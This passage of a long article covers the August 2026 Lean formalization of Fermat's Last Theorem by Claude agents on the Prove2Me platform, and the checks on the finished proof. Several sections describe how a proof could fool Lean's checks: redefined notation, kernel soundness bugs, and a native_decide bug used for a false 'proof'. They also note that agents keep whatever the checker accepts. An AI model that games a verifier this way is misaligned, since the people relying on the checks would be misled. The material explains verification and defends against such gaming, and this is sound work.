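A proof for all regular primes doesn't establish which primes are regular. Checking this from the definition requires class numbers, which are hard to compute even on paper. By 2025 the team had explicitly settled the exponents 5, 7, 11 and 13. Kummer had a far easier test, which says that p is regular unless it divides the numerator of one of the Bernoulli numbers B₂, B₄, …, Bₚ₋₃, a standard sequence of fractions. (The paper mistakenly says "denominator".) For example, 37 is not regular because it divides the numerator of B₃₂, which is 37 × 683 × 305,065,927. Proving in Lean that the test works was still on the team's list of future projects.

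Buzzard explains in his Xena post that the August proof's own argument works only for exponents of 17 and above, and that the theorem for regular primes covers the smaller ones.

### Reducing the theorem to the 1980s

Buzzard studied under Richard Taylor, who studied under Wiles. Since 2017 he has talked about formalizing the whole proof in Lean, and in 2023 he applied for funding. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, gave him about £1 million to cover October 2024 to September 2029.

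In the grant, Buzzard offered to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known by the end of the 1980s, rather than prove it completely. Buzzard (2026) recalls in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, a talk given in Exeter on 8 April, that formalization projects of the time covered at most a few hundred pages of ordinary mathematics, while a complete proof would need 2,000 or more, so he limited the goal. The reduction was roughly equivalent to formalizing the two papers of 1995 but not their references. It would produce a Lean proof that a precise list of older theorems, including Mazur's theorem from the 1970s, implies Fermat's Last Theorem.

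Buzzard wanted to find out what Lean could do, to make the proof something that readers can explore interactively, and to define in Lean the objects of the Langlands program, a large and still mostly open part of number theory. He told the Exeter audience that part of him also just wanted to check the proof, but that they shouldn't take this reason too seriously. *A Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Buzzard, 2023), the project's own description, points out that many recent theorems in his field could not even be stated in a proof assistant, because nobody had defined the objects they are about. He promised EPSRC the reduction, additions to Mathlib and an explorable document, so a finished proof by somebody else would meet only part of his commitments.

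Taylor planned the route, taking into account what Buzzard told him would be easy or hard in Lean. Like the 1990s proof, it begins by using Mazur's theorem to show that the Frey curve's mod p representation is irreducible. It then shows that the same representation must be reducible, which directly contradicts Mazur's theorem. The 1990s proof instead reached a contradiction by deriving a modular form of level 2 that cannot exist.

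A supposed solution to Fermat's equation, a^p + b^p = c^p, gives an elliptic curve, and the curve's p-torsion points give a Galois representation with very little ramification. The representation is unramified at every odd prime other than p that divides abc, because that prime's exponent in the curve's minimal discriminant is a multiple of p. Its ramification at 2 and p is mild. The project calls such representations "hardly ramified". Imperial College London's *Towards a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* gives the theorem that finishes the argument, which says that for every prime p ≥ 3, a hardly ramified mod p representation is reducible. This is a special case of a broader conjecture of Serre's, which Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger proved in the 2000s. The rest of the proof concerns representations in general and no longer needs the original elliptic curve.

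Suppose that a hardly ramified representation is irreducible. The next step is to show that it is potentially modular, which means that it becomes modular when restricted to the symmetries that fix some larger number field. A modularity lifting theorem, again of the form R = T, then helps to place it in a family of representations, one for each prime, whose Frobenius matrices have matching diagonal sums, so one can work at the prime 3 instead of p. A set of project notes, *Hardly ramified*, deals with the member of the family at 3, using results known in the 1980s and a bound due to Jean-Marc Fontaine. It follows that the diagonal sum for Frobenius at ℓ must be ℓ + 1. The original representation has the same sums modulo p, so it must be reducible, which contradicts the assumption.

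For the Frey curve, this would make the number of points modulo ℓ a multiple of p for almost every prime ℓ. A rational point of order p would have the same effect, but Mazur's theorem rules one out.

This argument does not use Ribet's theorem or the switch between 3 and 5, but it does need modular forms over number fields larger than the rational numbers. Mathlib had no definition of these forms.

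### The blueprint, and progress to mid-2026

The project divides the work using a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical prose that splits the proof into numbered definitions and lemmas. Patrick Massot wrote the software for making blueprints. Each blueprint includes a graph of how the definitions and lemmas depend on each other. Colors in the graph show how far each piece has got, and volunteers can start on any blue node.

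The plan was to work down from Fermat's Last Theorem towards results known in the 1980s, and up from what Mathlib already contained. Imperial College London's *A Blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem* compares the task to teaching a computer a graduate course, starting from most of an undergraduate degree and parts of some master's courses, including the definitions of elliptic curves and modular forms. According to a 2025 version of the text, *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, the computer would fill in details by itself only once they were "mathematically utterly obvious". By its own account, that version did not yet contain even a sketch of the full proof.

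Buzzard spent most of 2025 on the upward direction. With Salvatore Mercuri, Matthew Jasper and several others, he defined a space of automorphic forms (a broad generalization of modular forms) and proved that it is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known this since the 1960s, so the terms of the grant allowed him to assume it. He proved it anyway because he wanted the main objects of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib. By April 2026 the finite-dimensionality proof contained no `sorry`, and the group was moving the key definitions into the library.

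Alongside the project, number theorists and Lean users met in Oxford in July 2025 to start formalizing class field theory, which the regular-primes team had been forced to avoid. The Lean community's *Formalizing Class Field Theory* lists Buzzard as one of the two lecturers. Some of the older literature also turned out to be less solid than expected. Buzzard (2025), in *Formalizing Fermat*, announced a talk partly on "old mathematics which we've poked holes in".

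In early 2026 Buzzard turned to the downward direction. He lectured on the complete reduction at Imperial College and found nothing that particularly worried him. He still had to prove the modularity lifting theorem, which he planned to do on paper in three more lectures. He or his doctoral student Andrew Yang, one of the regular-primes team, would then start on the formal proof. He expected to have a clear blueprint of the reduction by the end of the year.

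After a year and a half of funded work, the project had a route, much of the groundwork and many definitions, but it was still years from its own limited goal. Its work was later used in a full proof, though not in the way its members had planned. Anthropic reports that the August proof's opening reduction follows the Imperial blueprint, and that its agents adapted 106 files from that project and the regular-primes code.

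### What AI had formalized by the spring of 2026

When Buzzard wrote his grant application, AI could not usefully translate mathematics into Lean. In Exeter, he gave two reasons. AI had only millions of lines of Lean to learn from, compared with billions of lines of Python, and there was no large collection of statements paired with their Lean translations. Both were still true in 2026, but AI systems had learned to translate mathematics into Lean anyway, and Buzzard reviewed the results so far.

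The company Math Inc began with the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out among larger numbers. In March 2026 it formalized the proof that a particular lattice is the densest way to pack equal spheres in 24 dimensions. Maryna Viazovska received a Fields Medal in 2022 for this result and its counterpart in eight dimensions.

Also in March, a group in Beijing called Archon formalized AI-generated solutions to two problems from First Proof. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof as a February challenge that gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions using AI models, which solved more than half.

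The closest precedent for the Fermat runs was a project by Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta. By November, they had already used 13,000 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus to formalize Darij Grinberg's 700-page textbook on algebraic combinatorics.

The table sets Buzzard's figures for these projects beside the human work and the August run. The daily rates are simple division.

| Work | Written by | Lines of Lean | Time | Lines per day |
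|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, to April 2026 | Mostly human volunteers | 2.25 million | 8.5 years | 700 |
| Regular primes, to 2024 | Six mathematicians | 10,000 | Just under 3 years | 10 |
| Two First Proof problems | Archon's AI, for $2,000 | 12,000 | 4 days | 3,000 |
| Sphere packing, 24 dimensions | Math Inc's AI | 200,000 | 1 week | 29,000 |
| Combinatorics textbook | Claude Opus agents, for $100,000 | 130,000 | 1 week | 19,000 |
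| Fermat, August 2026 | Claude agents | 13 million | 11 days | 1.2 million |

Line counts are a crude measure because Mathlib contributors spend much of their time making code shorter and more general, and because about 2.5 million lines of the August proof are generated boilerplate. Even without the boilerplate, the August proof is about 50 times as long as the sphere packing proof.

The human contribution to the AI projects is harder to quantify. People chose the targets and in most cases had also written the proofs in ordinary language. Buzzard stressed a less visible contribution, the definitions that humans had already worked out in Mathlib. Any other definition these projects needed took only a few lines. For example, the three First Proof problems that AI had formalized by then are about polynomials, graphs and matrices, and the lattice in the sphere-packing proof is generated by adding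 and subtracting 24 explicit vectors.

Meta's agents had formalized 700 pages in a week for about $150 a page. A full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 2,000 or 3,000 pages, so at that rate formalizing it would take about a month and cost less than half a million dollars. Buzzard joked that he could spend the grant on a cruise, come back in 2028, and use the tools available then to finish the job in a week.

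He didn't believe it, because the full proof needs definitions that Mathlib lacked, such as that of Shimura varieties, which are higher-dimensional relatives of modular curves. As a test, he had asked an AI to define Hilbert modular forms, a generalization of modular forms that his own route requires. Its attempts improved, but only the third was nearly right, and by then he thought it would have been easier to write the definition himself. He set the AI companies two challenges. One was to formalize Mazur's theorem, which could already be stated in Mathlib but has a proof that fills a 150-page paper. The other was only to define certain spaces that classify higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. He thought every known proof needed both.

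The objection is a good one for someone building a library, where a clumsy definition causes trouble for everyone who uses it later, as the definition of the ring of integers did. It matters less to a team that wants only one theorem, because that team can use an ugly definition or one that covers only the case at hand. Buzzard's talk did not separate these two aims, understandably, since his own project had both.

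He told the audience he was still confident of reaching the 1980s by 2029, but did not really see a path to formalizing everything by then. AI optimists, he added, would say that it would all be done within a year. The formalization was finished almost eight months before that year was up. Buzzard was also following the AI tools, and he organized a workshop in London for 6 to 10 July, where the sponsor, the company Logos Research, proposed trying AI on the prerequisites of his proof and perhaps on its main ideas. Anthropic's agents started work four weeks later.

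## August 2026: dozens of agents finish the first formalization in 11 days

Tianyi Peng works at Anthropic and has a research group at Columbia University that develops software for formalizing mathematics with AI. He wanted to see how far Claude could get with Fermat's Last Theorem. The first attempts failed. Anthropic's September post says the agents had some early success, but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from the Columbia lab where Peng works, adds that the agents duplicated work.

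A language model can only process a limited amount of text at once, and this proof has tens of thousands of intermediate statements. An agent that doesn't know whether another agent has already proved a lemma may well prove it again. If it states the lemma slightly differently, code written for one version won't work with the other.

Some of this early work survived and makes up about 7% of the finished proof, or roughly 700,000 lines, not counting generated boilerplate. That is more than three times the length of the sphere packing proof from March. The August run therefore built on existing work, and the 11 days presumably exclude the time spent on the failed attempts.

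Anthropic then moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia and elsewhere, and this attempt succeeded. DAPLab concludes that the environments agents work in "matter as much as the models themselves". That may be right, but the lab is judging its own platform from a before-and-after comparison, without a controlled experiment. By November a stronger model did not need Prove2Me.

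### How Prove2Me divides a proof

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a large formalization is hard to share out in the obvious way, by writing the main argument with a `sorry` at every gap and letting agents fill the gaps. When a file changes, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, even if the change affects a proof but not its statement. Agents who edit the same files also get in each other's way.

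Prove2Me therefore keeps statements and proofs in separate files. Its unit of work is the card, which contains one theorem statement in Lean ending in `sorry`, a plain-language description, and a list of the definitions and library files the statement needs. Nobody can change the statement once an agent has posted it. To prove a card, an agent submits a file with a theorem named `solution` that has exactly the same statement and no `sorry`. The platform compiles the file and checks that the two statements match. An agent can also disprove a card by proving the negation of its statement.

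A proof may use other cards, including unproved ones. Chen and colleagues call this a proof-sketch. It shows that one card follows from several others, which become its children in a graph that all the agents share. Any agent can split a card this way.

Their example is a theorem about cubes that Hao Huang proved in 2019. An ordinary cube has eight corners, and among any five of them, at least one shares edges with two or more of the other four. Huang proved that if we choose more than half of the 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional cube, some chosen corner shares edges with at least √n other chosen corners.

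The proof uses a matrix with a row and a column for each corner. The entry for two corners is 1 or −1 if an edge connects them and 0 if not, with the signs in a carefully chosen pattern. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a number by which the matrix multiplies some nonzero vector. The sketch splits Huang's theorem into three main cards:

- Spectrum: half of this matrix's eigenvalues are √n and the other half are −√n.
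- Interlacing: if we delete k rows and the matching k columns of a symmetric matrix, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least the (k + 1)-th largest eigenvalue of the original.
- Degree: in a graph with a symmetric matrix of this kind, some corner has at least as many neighbors as the largest eigenvalue.

For the ordinary cube, the eigenvalues are √3 four times and −√3 four times. Choosing five corners means deleting three rows and three columns, so the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least the fourth largest of the original, which is √3. The degree card then implies that some chosen corner has at least √3 chosen neighbors, or about 1.73, and therefore at least two, since the number of neighbors is whole. The same argument works in n dimensions. The sketch also imports a helper card, which confirms that the nonzero entries of the matrix match the edges of the cube.

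Suppose that agents have proved everything except the spectrum card. The graph then looks like this:

```
Huang's theorem           open (sketch accepted)
├── spectrum              open
├── interlacing           proved
├── degree                proved
└── matrix matches edges  proved
```

An agent looking for work can query the graph for open cards that are ready. Here it would find the spectrum card, which it can work on without compiling Huang's theorem. Once the platform accepts a proof of the spectrum card, Huang's theorem has no open children left, so the platform marks it proved too. The platform then applies the same test to any card that depends on Huang's theorem, and so on up the graph. An agent that finds the spectrum card too hard can instead submit a sketch for it, which adds a new layer of open cards below.

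Because statements never change, a sketch stays valid however its children are proved. But nobody can repair a false card, so its parent stays open until an agent posts a corrected card and a new sketch that uses it. During the work on Huang's theorem, one agent's sketch imported a card whose statement lacked a condition for a boundary case. A second agent disproved the card, and the first posted a corrected version, which the agents then used to complete that branch.

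The ordinary-language descriptions make the cards searchable. Agents are instructed to search before posting a new card, and a proof can import any card already proved. Anthropic says that this led to a simpler proof, although the finished code still repeats many statements.

The largest earlier Prove2Me project that Chen and colleagues list is a textbook on bandit algorithms, a branch of machine learning. Six agents formalized it in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines. The Fermat proof is almost 90 times as long.

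### The model, the people and the borrowed code

The agents ran on an internal, general-purpose research model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Their harness combined Prove2Me with software based on Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic gives the number of agents only as "dozens". Together they wrote about six billion output tokens, or about 200,000 per theorem proved and 460 per line of finished code. Few lines of Lean are nearly that long, so most of the tokens must have gone into reasoning, messages and failed attempts. Buzzard wondered in his Xena post whether Anthropic had spent more than the £1 million he has for five years.

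According to Anthropic's background paper, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal. The September post quotes two of Peng's comments: "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". Making the first comment takes some mathematical knowledge, since a scheme is the modern algebraic way to define a geometric object such as a Jacobian, but neither comment contains instructions for proving anything.

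Martin describes the human role a little more strongly, as "direction from a researcher", in a post that stresses that there was no such direction in November. At least one human remark was about the mathematics. After the agents had finished the part of the proof based on Mazur's work, a reviewer pointed out that they had followed his 1977 argument, not the 1978 one that people usually cite. An agent reread the proof and agreed.

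On Prove2Me's public projects, a person has to confirm the goal, the definitions and the main intermediate statements one by one before work begins. In the Fermat run, the agents wrote all the statements below the goal and checked them for each other.

The agents had a great deal of human mathematics to work from, including Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's exposition and all of Mathlib. They adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and the regular-primes code. These make up fewer than one in 500 of the roughly 60,000 files in the published proof, but the argument depends on them. According to Claude's later assessment, the treatment of deformation rings (the R in R = T) comes partly from the Imperial files.

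The regular-primes code covers the exponents below 17, where the agents' version of Mazur's argument does not always work. The argument derives a contradiction from the assumption that the Frey curve has a rational point of order p, using the difference between two cusps of the modular curve X₀(p). This difference is a point on the Jacobian of X₀(p). Its order is the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms, and the argument works only if this order is more than 1. For p = 5, 7 and 13 the fractions are 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so the order is 1 and the argument fails. For p = 17 the fraction is 4/3, so the order is 4, and it is more than 1 for every larger prime too.

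### How the agents checked one another's statements

A false card cannot lead to a false theorem, because the kernel will not accept a proof of it, but agents can waste a lot of time trying to prove it or building large sketches on it. Other agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone worked on it, and Anthropic says they caught several false ones early. The details come from excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the background paper. Claude chose most of them, and Anthropic has not independently verified the mathematics they contain.

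A check of this kind was less strict than a proof. On 8 August an agent reviewed some statements needed to show that no elliptic curve over the rational numbers has a rational point of order 19. One of them listed the rational points on the curve

y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15

as (5, 9), (5, −10) and the point at infinity. The agent substituted x = 5 and y = 9, got 90 on both sides, and did the same for the other point. For the claim that there are no further points, it relied on published results by the number theorist John Cremona. That was enough to show that the card was worth working on, but the card still needed a full proof in Lean.

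Agents also corrected each other's plans. On 9 August an agent was relying on the claim that certain power series have coefficients with bounded denominators. Another agent told it that this was wrong. A simplified version of the counterexample is

q/(p + q) = q/p − q²/p² + q³/p³ − …

where the denominators are higher and higher powers of p. The first agent gave up its method of proof, while noting that the statement it wanted to prove might still be true.

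On the morning of 15 August, agents found a false statement in one branch of the proof. They corrected it, and less than three hours later agents had proved the whole branch. In a note on the correction, an agent refers to one of the cards as "v6", which suggests that the branch had been corrected before.

Reviewers made mistakes too. On 17 August, the last day, a reviewer reported that a lemma it had approved that morning was false. Another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer "had argued instead of computed". No one had yet started a proof that used the lemma.

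It happened again that evening, about an hour and a half before the end. The reviewer had accepted a step in a lemma that amounts to canceling a common factor, concluding that two maps F and G are equal because r times F equals r times G. This works for whole numbers when r is not zero, but it fails for hours on a clock face, where doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock. It can fail in the same way for points on elliptic curves and their higher-dimensional relatives. The step would have been valid if both maps respected addition, but the lemma didn't assume that they did. After another agent objected, the reviewer rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction. Earlier that evening, an agent had made a similar mistake while writing a statement and noticed it without help.

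In these cases, some agents caught mistakes that others had missed, even though all of them were copies of one model and might be expected to overlook the same things. The excerpts naturally show mistakes that somebody caught, however. If every reviewer had missed a false card, it would have done no lasting harm, because every card in the final proof needed its own proof and no agent could have proved the false one.

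The agents also checked estimates of difficulty. Late on 10 August, one agent examined a lemma that another had expected to take days. It realized that the lemma, as stated for all semistable curves, depended on Ribet's level lowering theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. The case of the Frey curve did not need that theorem. The argument required a prime whose exponent in the curve's minimal discriminant is not a multiple of p, and 2 is always such a prime for the Frey curve.

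### From 7 to 17 August

The run began in the early hours of Friday, 7 August. The card for Fermat's Last Theorem went to the top of the graph later that day. The table lists the main results in the order the platform marked them as proved. All times are US Eastern.

| Date | Result | Theorems proved so far |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | The extra primes used by Taylor and Wiles exist | |
| 8 August | No rational points of order 19; the switch between 3 and 5 | About 2,100 |
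| 11 August | The Frey curve's mod p representation is irreducible (Mazur) | |
| 12 August | | More than 10,000 |
| 14 August | The central step of Ribet's theorem | |
| 15 August | Sixteen steps relating modular forms to Galois representations (Eichler–Shimura), pending one more result | |
| 17 August, 11:05 am | The Langlands–Tunnell theorem | |
| 17 August, 10:00 pm | Modularity lifting, Ribet's theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem | About 30,300 |

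For the theorems named after people, the agents proved only the cases that the argument needs.

The agents proved almost two theorems a minute on average, and roughly two thirds of the total in the second half of the run. The final proof uses 29,511 of the roughly 30,300 theorems, so fewer than 3% went unused. This fits how the platform works, since agents mostly prove cards that another proof already needs.

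The agents often greatly overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of 11 August, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's argument would take one to three weeks. By mid-afternoon, they had reduced the estimate to between a few days and a week. They proved the last part at about 9:40 that evening. In April, Buzzard had challenged the AI companies to formalize Mazur's full theorem. The agents had done only the part that rules out a reducible representation for the Frey curve, which is the part that a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem requires.

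Something similar happened on 16 August with a step in the Langlands–Tunnell argument. At noon one agent passed the step to another, estimating that it would take weeks. The second agent submitted a 7,300-line proof, which the platform accepted on the first try at 2:16 pm. The agent said it was this quick mostly because a proof it had written two days earlier already contained the hard part "in disguise". The estimate had not included that earlier work. Another agent's card that depended on the result was proved four minutes later.

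Some delays had little to do with number theory. On 15 August a file failed to compile because Mathlib uses the name `Gamma` for both a function and a family of groups, which made the agent's use of the name ambiguous in Lean.

The dates in the table can mislead readers about when the agents did the work. The agents had proved the central step of Ribet's theorem by 14 August, but the theorem stayed open for three more days because other cards below it were still open. This is also why so much was finished at once at the end. At 10:00 pm on 17 August the platform accepted a proof of the last open card, and within seconds it marked the modularity lifting theorem, Ribet's theorem and, at 10:00:57, Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

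Several agents queried the platform again to make sure. At 10:25 someone on the team asked in the group chat whether the whole theorem was formalized. An agent answered that each of the roughly 30,000 cards had a machine-checked proof, but that the platform had checked each proof separately, against only the statements of the card's children. It wrote that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check" until the team had recompiled everything from source.

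## September 2026: how the first formalization was checked, and what kind of proof it is

The agent was right to wait for the recheck. Nobody had yet run the whole proof through Lean at once, and the claim that the separately checked cards fitted together was based on the platform's own records.

Suppose one card states that 1 = 2 and another that 2 = 1. Each follows from the other by swapping the two sides, so Lean would accept a proof of either one that assumes the other. Prove2Me should leave both cards open forever, because it marks a card as proved only after all its children are proved. But only the platform's software enforces that rule, so a fault in it could have let circular proofs through. A fault could also have matched a proof with an outdated statement, or compiled two cards with different definitions under the same name.

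### From separate cards to one build

On the morning of 18 August, Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 cards from source, outside the platform. According to an agent's message from the night before, this was meant to establish that each proof proved exactly the statement on its card and used no axioms except the standard three and the card's declared children, which act as axioms until they are proved. It was also meant to establish that the links between cards contained no circles like the one above.

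This still dealt with the cards one at a time. On 19 August the team built the entire tree as a single Lean project. The agent had expected this to take about a week, mostly to remove duplicate code. The published version still has many duplicates, so the team apparently found it could leave them in.

In a single project, a proof can use only theorems that Lean has already accepted. Neither of the two cards about 1 and 2 could come first, so the build would fail. It would also fail if the statement proved for a theorem differed from the statement that other proofs used.

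A build can succeed without checking the main theorem if it doesn't compile the file that contains it. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who announce Lean proofs, therefore asks whether the build compiles that file. It also asks them to print the axioms the theorem depends on. Anthropic made this axiom check part of the build, which fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms. A single `sorry` in anything the theorem depends on would add a fourth axiom and make the build fail.

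The agents' final theorem was the elementary version, which covers positive whole numbers and exponents greater than 2. The same build derives Mathlib's `FermatLastTheorem` from it.

### Comparator

These checks work well against mistakes but less well against code written to deceive. For example, a file could redefine the power sign so that aⁿ is always 1. Fermat's Last Theorem would then reduce to 1 + 1 ≠ 1. The kernel would accept a one-line proof, and both the axiom list and the theorem on the screen would look normal.

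The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, has a tool called comparator for such cases. Its documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, describes two inputs. One is a trusted reference file that states the theorem and leaves the proof as `sorry`, and the other is the proof somebody has submitted. The tool then works through these steps:

1. It compiles both files in a sandbox, which limits what any malicious code in them can change on the computer.
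2. It exports both to a simple format that contains the definitions, statements and proof objects, but no notation or tactics.
3. It compares the two versions of the statement, including every definition that the statement depends on.
4. It checks the proof's axioms against a list of permitted ones.
5. It runs the whole submission through Lean's kernel again from scratch.

The third step would expose the redefined power sign, and the last would expose a theorem that a program had added to Lean's memory without a kernel check. For the August proof, the reference file imported only Mathlib, so nothing the agents wrote could affect its meaning. Comparator confirmed that the proof matched the reference statement and used no other axioms.

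A person still has to read the reference file, since comparator takes it on trust.

### A second kernel

Comparator normally uses Lean's official kernel, so it cannot reveal a bug in that kernel. Anthropic also ran nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, which accepted every definition and theorem in the proof. The team had modified nanoda to make it faster and published the changes, which Anthropic says did not alter its rules for checking proofs.

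With two kernels, a false theorem can get through only if both accept it. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but in July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. The conjecture is a famous problem about halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The file, produced with help from AI, contained no `sorry`. In a postmortem excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the file relied on two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but a different bug made the old version accept an invalid expression that the file contained there. De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, provided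 that users keep both kernels up to date.

Lean's developers fixed the official kernel within days. Three more bugs followed in August, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported these three using the company's internal models. The table draws on the release notes *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference.

| Bug in the official kernel | Release with the fix | Did nanoda catch the false proof? |
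|---|---|---|
| It skipped a check on some definitions built from other types | 28 July | Yes, in its current version |
| Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | 21 August | Yes |
| It could mistake a proof for ordinary data | 21 August | No |
| A counter in memory could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB free | 21 August | Unaffected |

The third bug is the worrying one, because both kernels had it. The developers believe that a third kernel, lean4lean, did not.

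According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), all three August bugs require a deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician would not trigger them by writing ordinary Lean. This is less reassuring when AI agents write the proof, because they try many things and keep whatever the checker accepts.

The August proof's files later moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, which contains the fix for the July bug. A proof that relied on that bug would have stopped compiling. Kevin Buzzard also checked for cheating by compiling the code himself and running comparator on it, apparently on a machine that Anthropic had given him access to, and Xena reports that it "checks out".

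Besides running the tools, Buzzard asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He read the 100 or so lines it returned, which defined a convenience tactic. Such lines were a sensible place to look, because the July bug could be reached only through a program that sends a definition straight to the kernel. The search could still have missed something, since an agent did the flagging and tactics inside a proof can run programs too. Buzzard judged a hack extremely unlikely, and he also pointed out that the code plainly develops the mathematics the proof needs. That seems a better argument than the search, because an agent that had found a way to prove anything would have had little need to write millions of lines about modular curves.

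Some errors would escape all of these checks. Lean's logic could be inconsistent, though that would also undermine Mathlib. Both kernels could share an undiscovered bug, or every reader could have misread the reference statement.

### A false proof that fits in the margin

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a much shorter "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows it in Lean 4.33.1 with the blue check marks beside it. The "proof" relies on a bug that the company came across while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to try out a method of code review.

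The trick depends on native evaluation. Lean can prove some statements by calculation. Normally the kernel does the calculation by following the definitions, which can be slow. With the `native_decide` tactic, Lean instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and accepts the answer as an axiom. The result is reliable only if the compiled code always agrees with the definitions.

The compiled code for one function, which cuts a piece out of a text, didn't match the function's definition. Trail of Bits asked for a one-byte piece starting at an astronomically large position. By definition the result is empty, because the text ends long before that position, but the compiled code returned the entire original text, "a truly marvelous proof". Lean could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's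 Last Theorem.

The list of axioms gives the trick away:

```
[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1]
```

The fourth axiom records the answer that Lean took from compiled code. The August proof has no such axiom, so it does not depend on native evaluation. This bug therefore could not have helped to prove it, even on an affected version of Lean. Comparator would also have rejected the short proof, because the fourth axiom is not on the permitted list.

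Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days. The kernel had correctly derived a false theorem from a false axiom. Anyone who relied on the check marks would have been fooled, but printing the axioms would have revealed the problem immediately. The kernel bugs of July and August were more serious in this respect, because the axiom list does not show whether the kernel has accepted an invalid step.

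### Thirteen million lines

The proof consists of 60,474 files. Prove2Me keeps each theorem's statement and proof in separate files, so the 29,511 theorems would account for 59,022 of them. The proof files also contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas, or about 18 per theorem, which the agents proved for use within a single file.

Most of what is known about the code's quality comes from Claude. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with the Imperial project's work. Anthropic's background paper includes parts of Claude's answer, which is fairly unflattering.

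Generated preambles make up 31% of the code by size. Lean fills in many details by searching the rules a file has imported, so a new import can lead the search to a different rule and break a proof that used to work. The preambles switch off some of these rules to keep each proof in the environment where an agent wrote it.

Working on separate cards also led to a lot of repetition. Around 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files appear word for word in at least one other proof file. About a fifth of the lines in those files are exact copies of code elsewhere, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. An agent could search for cards, but a small lemma inside another agent's proof file was not a card, so proving the lemma again was often easier.

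Many of the proofs take a lot of computation to check. Lean limits how much computation it uses on a proof, and the project's default limit is 20 times Lean's. About 11,700 files override the project's default, with limits of up to 2,000 times Lean's default or no limit at all. A complete build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. Buzzard found that this was nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib takes.

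The code is also fragile. Updating it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repairs. Some of this may come from a new default in how strictly Lean compares types, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) names as the change most likely to need attention. The old proof remains valid under the old version of Lean, but anyone who wants to use it alongside current mathematics has to keep repairing it or have an AI do so.

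People will find the August proof hard to read. The agents' comments mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, so Anthropic removed them before publication, and many lemmas have machine-generated names. Buzzard found the code sluggish to explore in Lean even on a machine with 500 GB of memory, and preferred web pages that Anthropic supplied. According to the project's documentation, the code "has not been refereed as mathematics". Expert readers found the gap in Wiles's argument in 1993, whereas confidence in the August proof comes almost entirely from the kernels and from the few lines that state the theorem.

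### Special cases of the famous theorems

The agents proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet, Wiles, Langlands and Tunnell only in the cases they needed, so the documentation warns against citing any of these proofs as a formalization of the general result.

Some definitions are restricted too. The code defines semistability and modularity for a particular equation, whereas mathematicians usually treat them as properties of the curve, which many equations can describe. The choice of equation can matter. For example, the Frey curve written as y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) appears to degenerate at 2 in the worse of the two ways, and it takes a change of variables to see that the degeneration is the milder kind. A general library would need a definition that gives the same answer for every equation of the same curve, or a proof that the choice makes no difference.

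These restrictions don't weaken Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement involves no curves or modular forms. If a restricted theorem had been too narrow for the Frey curve, the next proof in the chain would have failed to compile. The restrictions matter to a number theorist who wants to apply Mazur's or Ribet's theorem to another curve, because the August code may not cover that curve.

Published accounts differ slightly on which prime exponents the main argument covers. Xena says it covers 17 and above, and that the theorem for regular primes covers the rest. Anthropic's background paper says that the agents' version of Mazur's argument also works for 11, and that the other small primes need separate arguments. A simple calculation supports Anthropic's claim about 11. The argument requires (p − 1)/12, in lowest terms, to have a numerator greater than 1, and for p = 11 the fraction is 5/6.

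The difference doesn't affect the result, because the regular-primes code covers 5, 7, 11 and 13, which are all the primes between 3 and 17. The final statement covers every exponent from 3 up, so the kernel would have rejected a proof that left one out.

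## November 2026: how the 1,000 agents were organized

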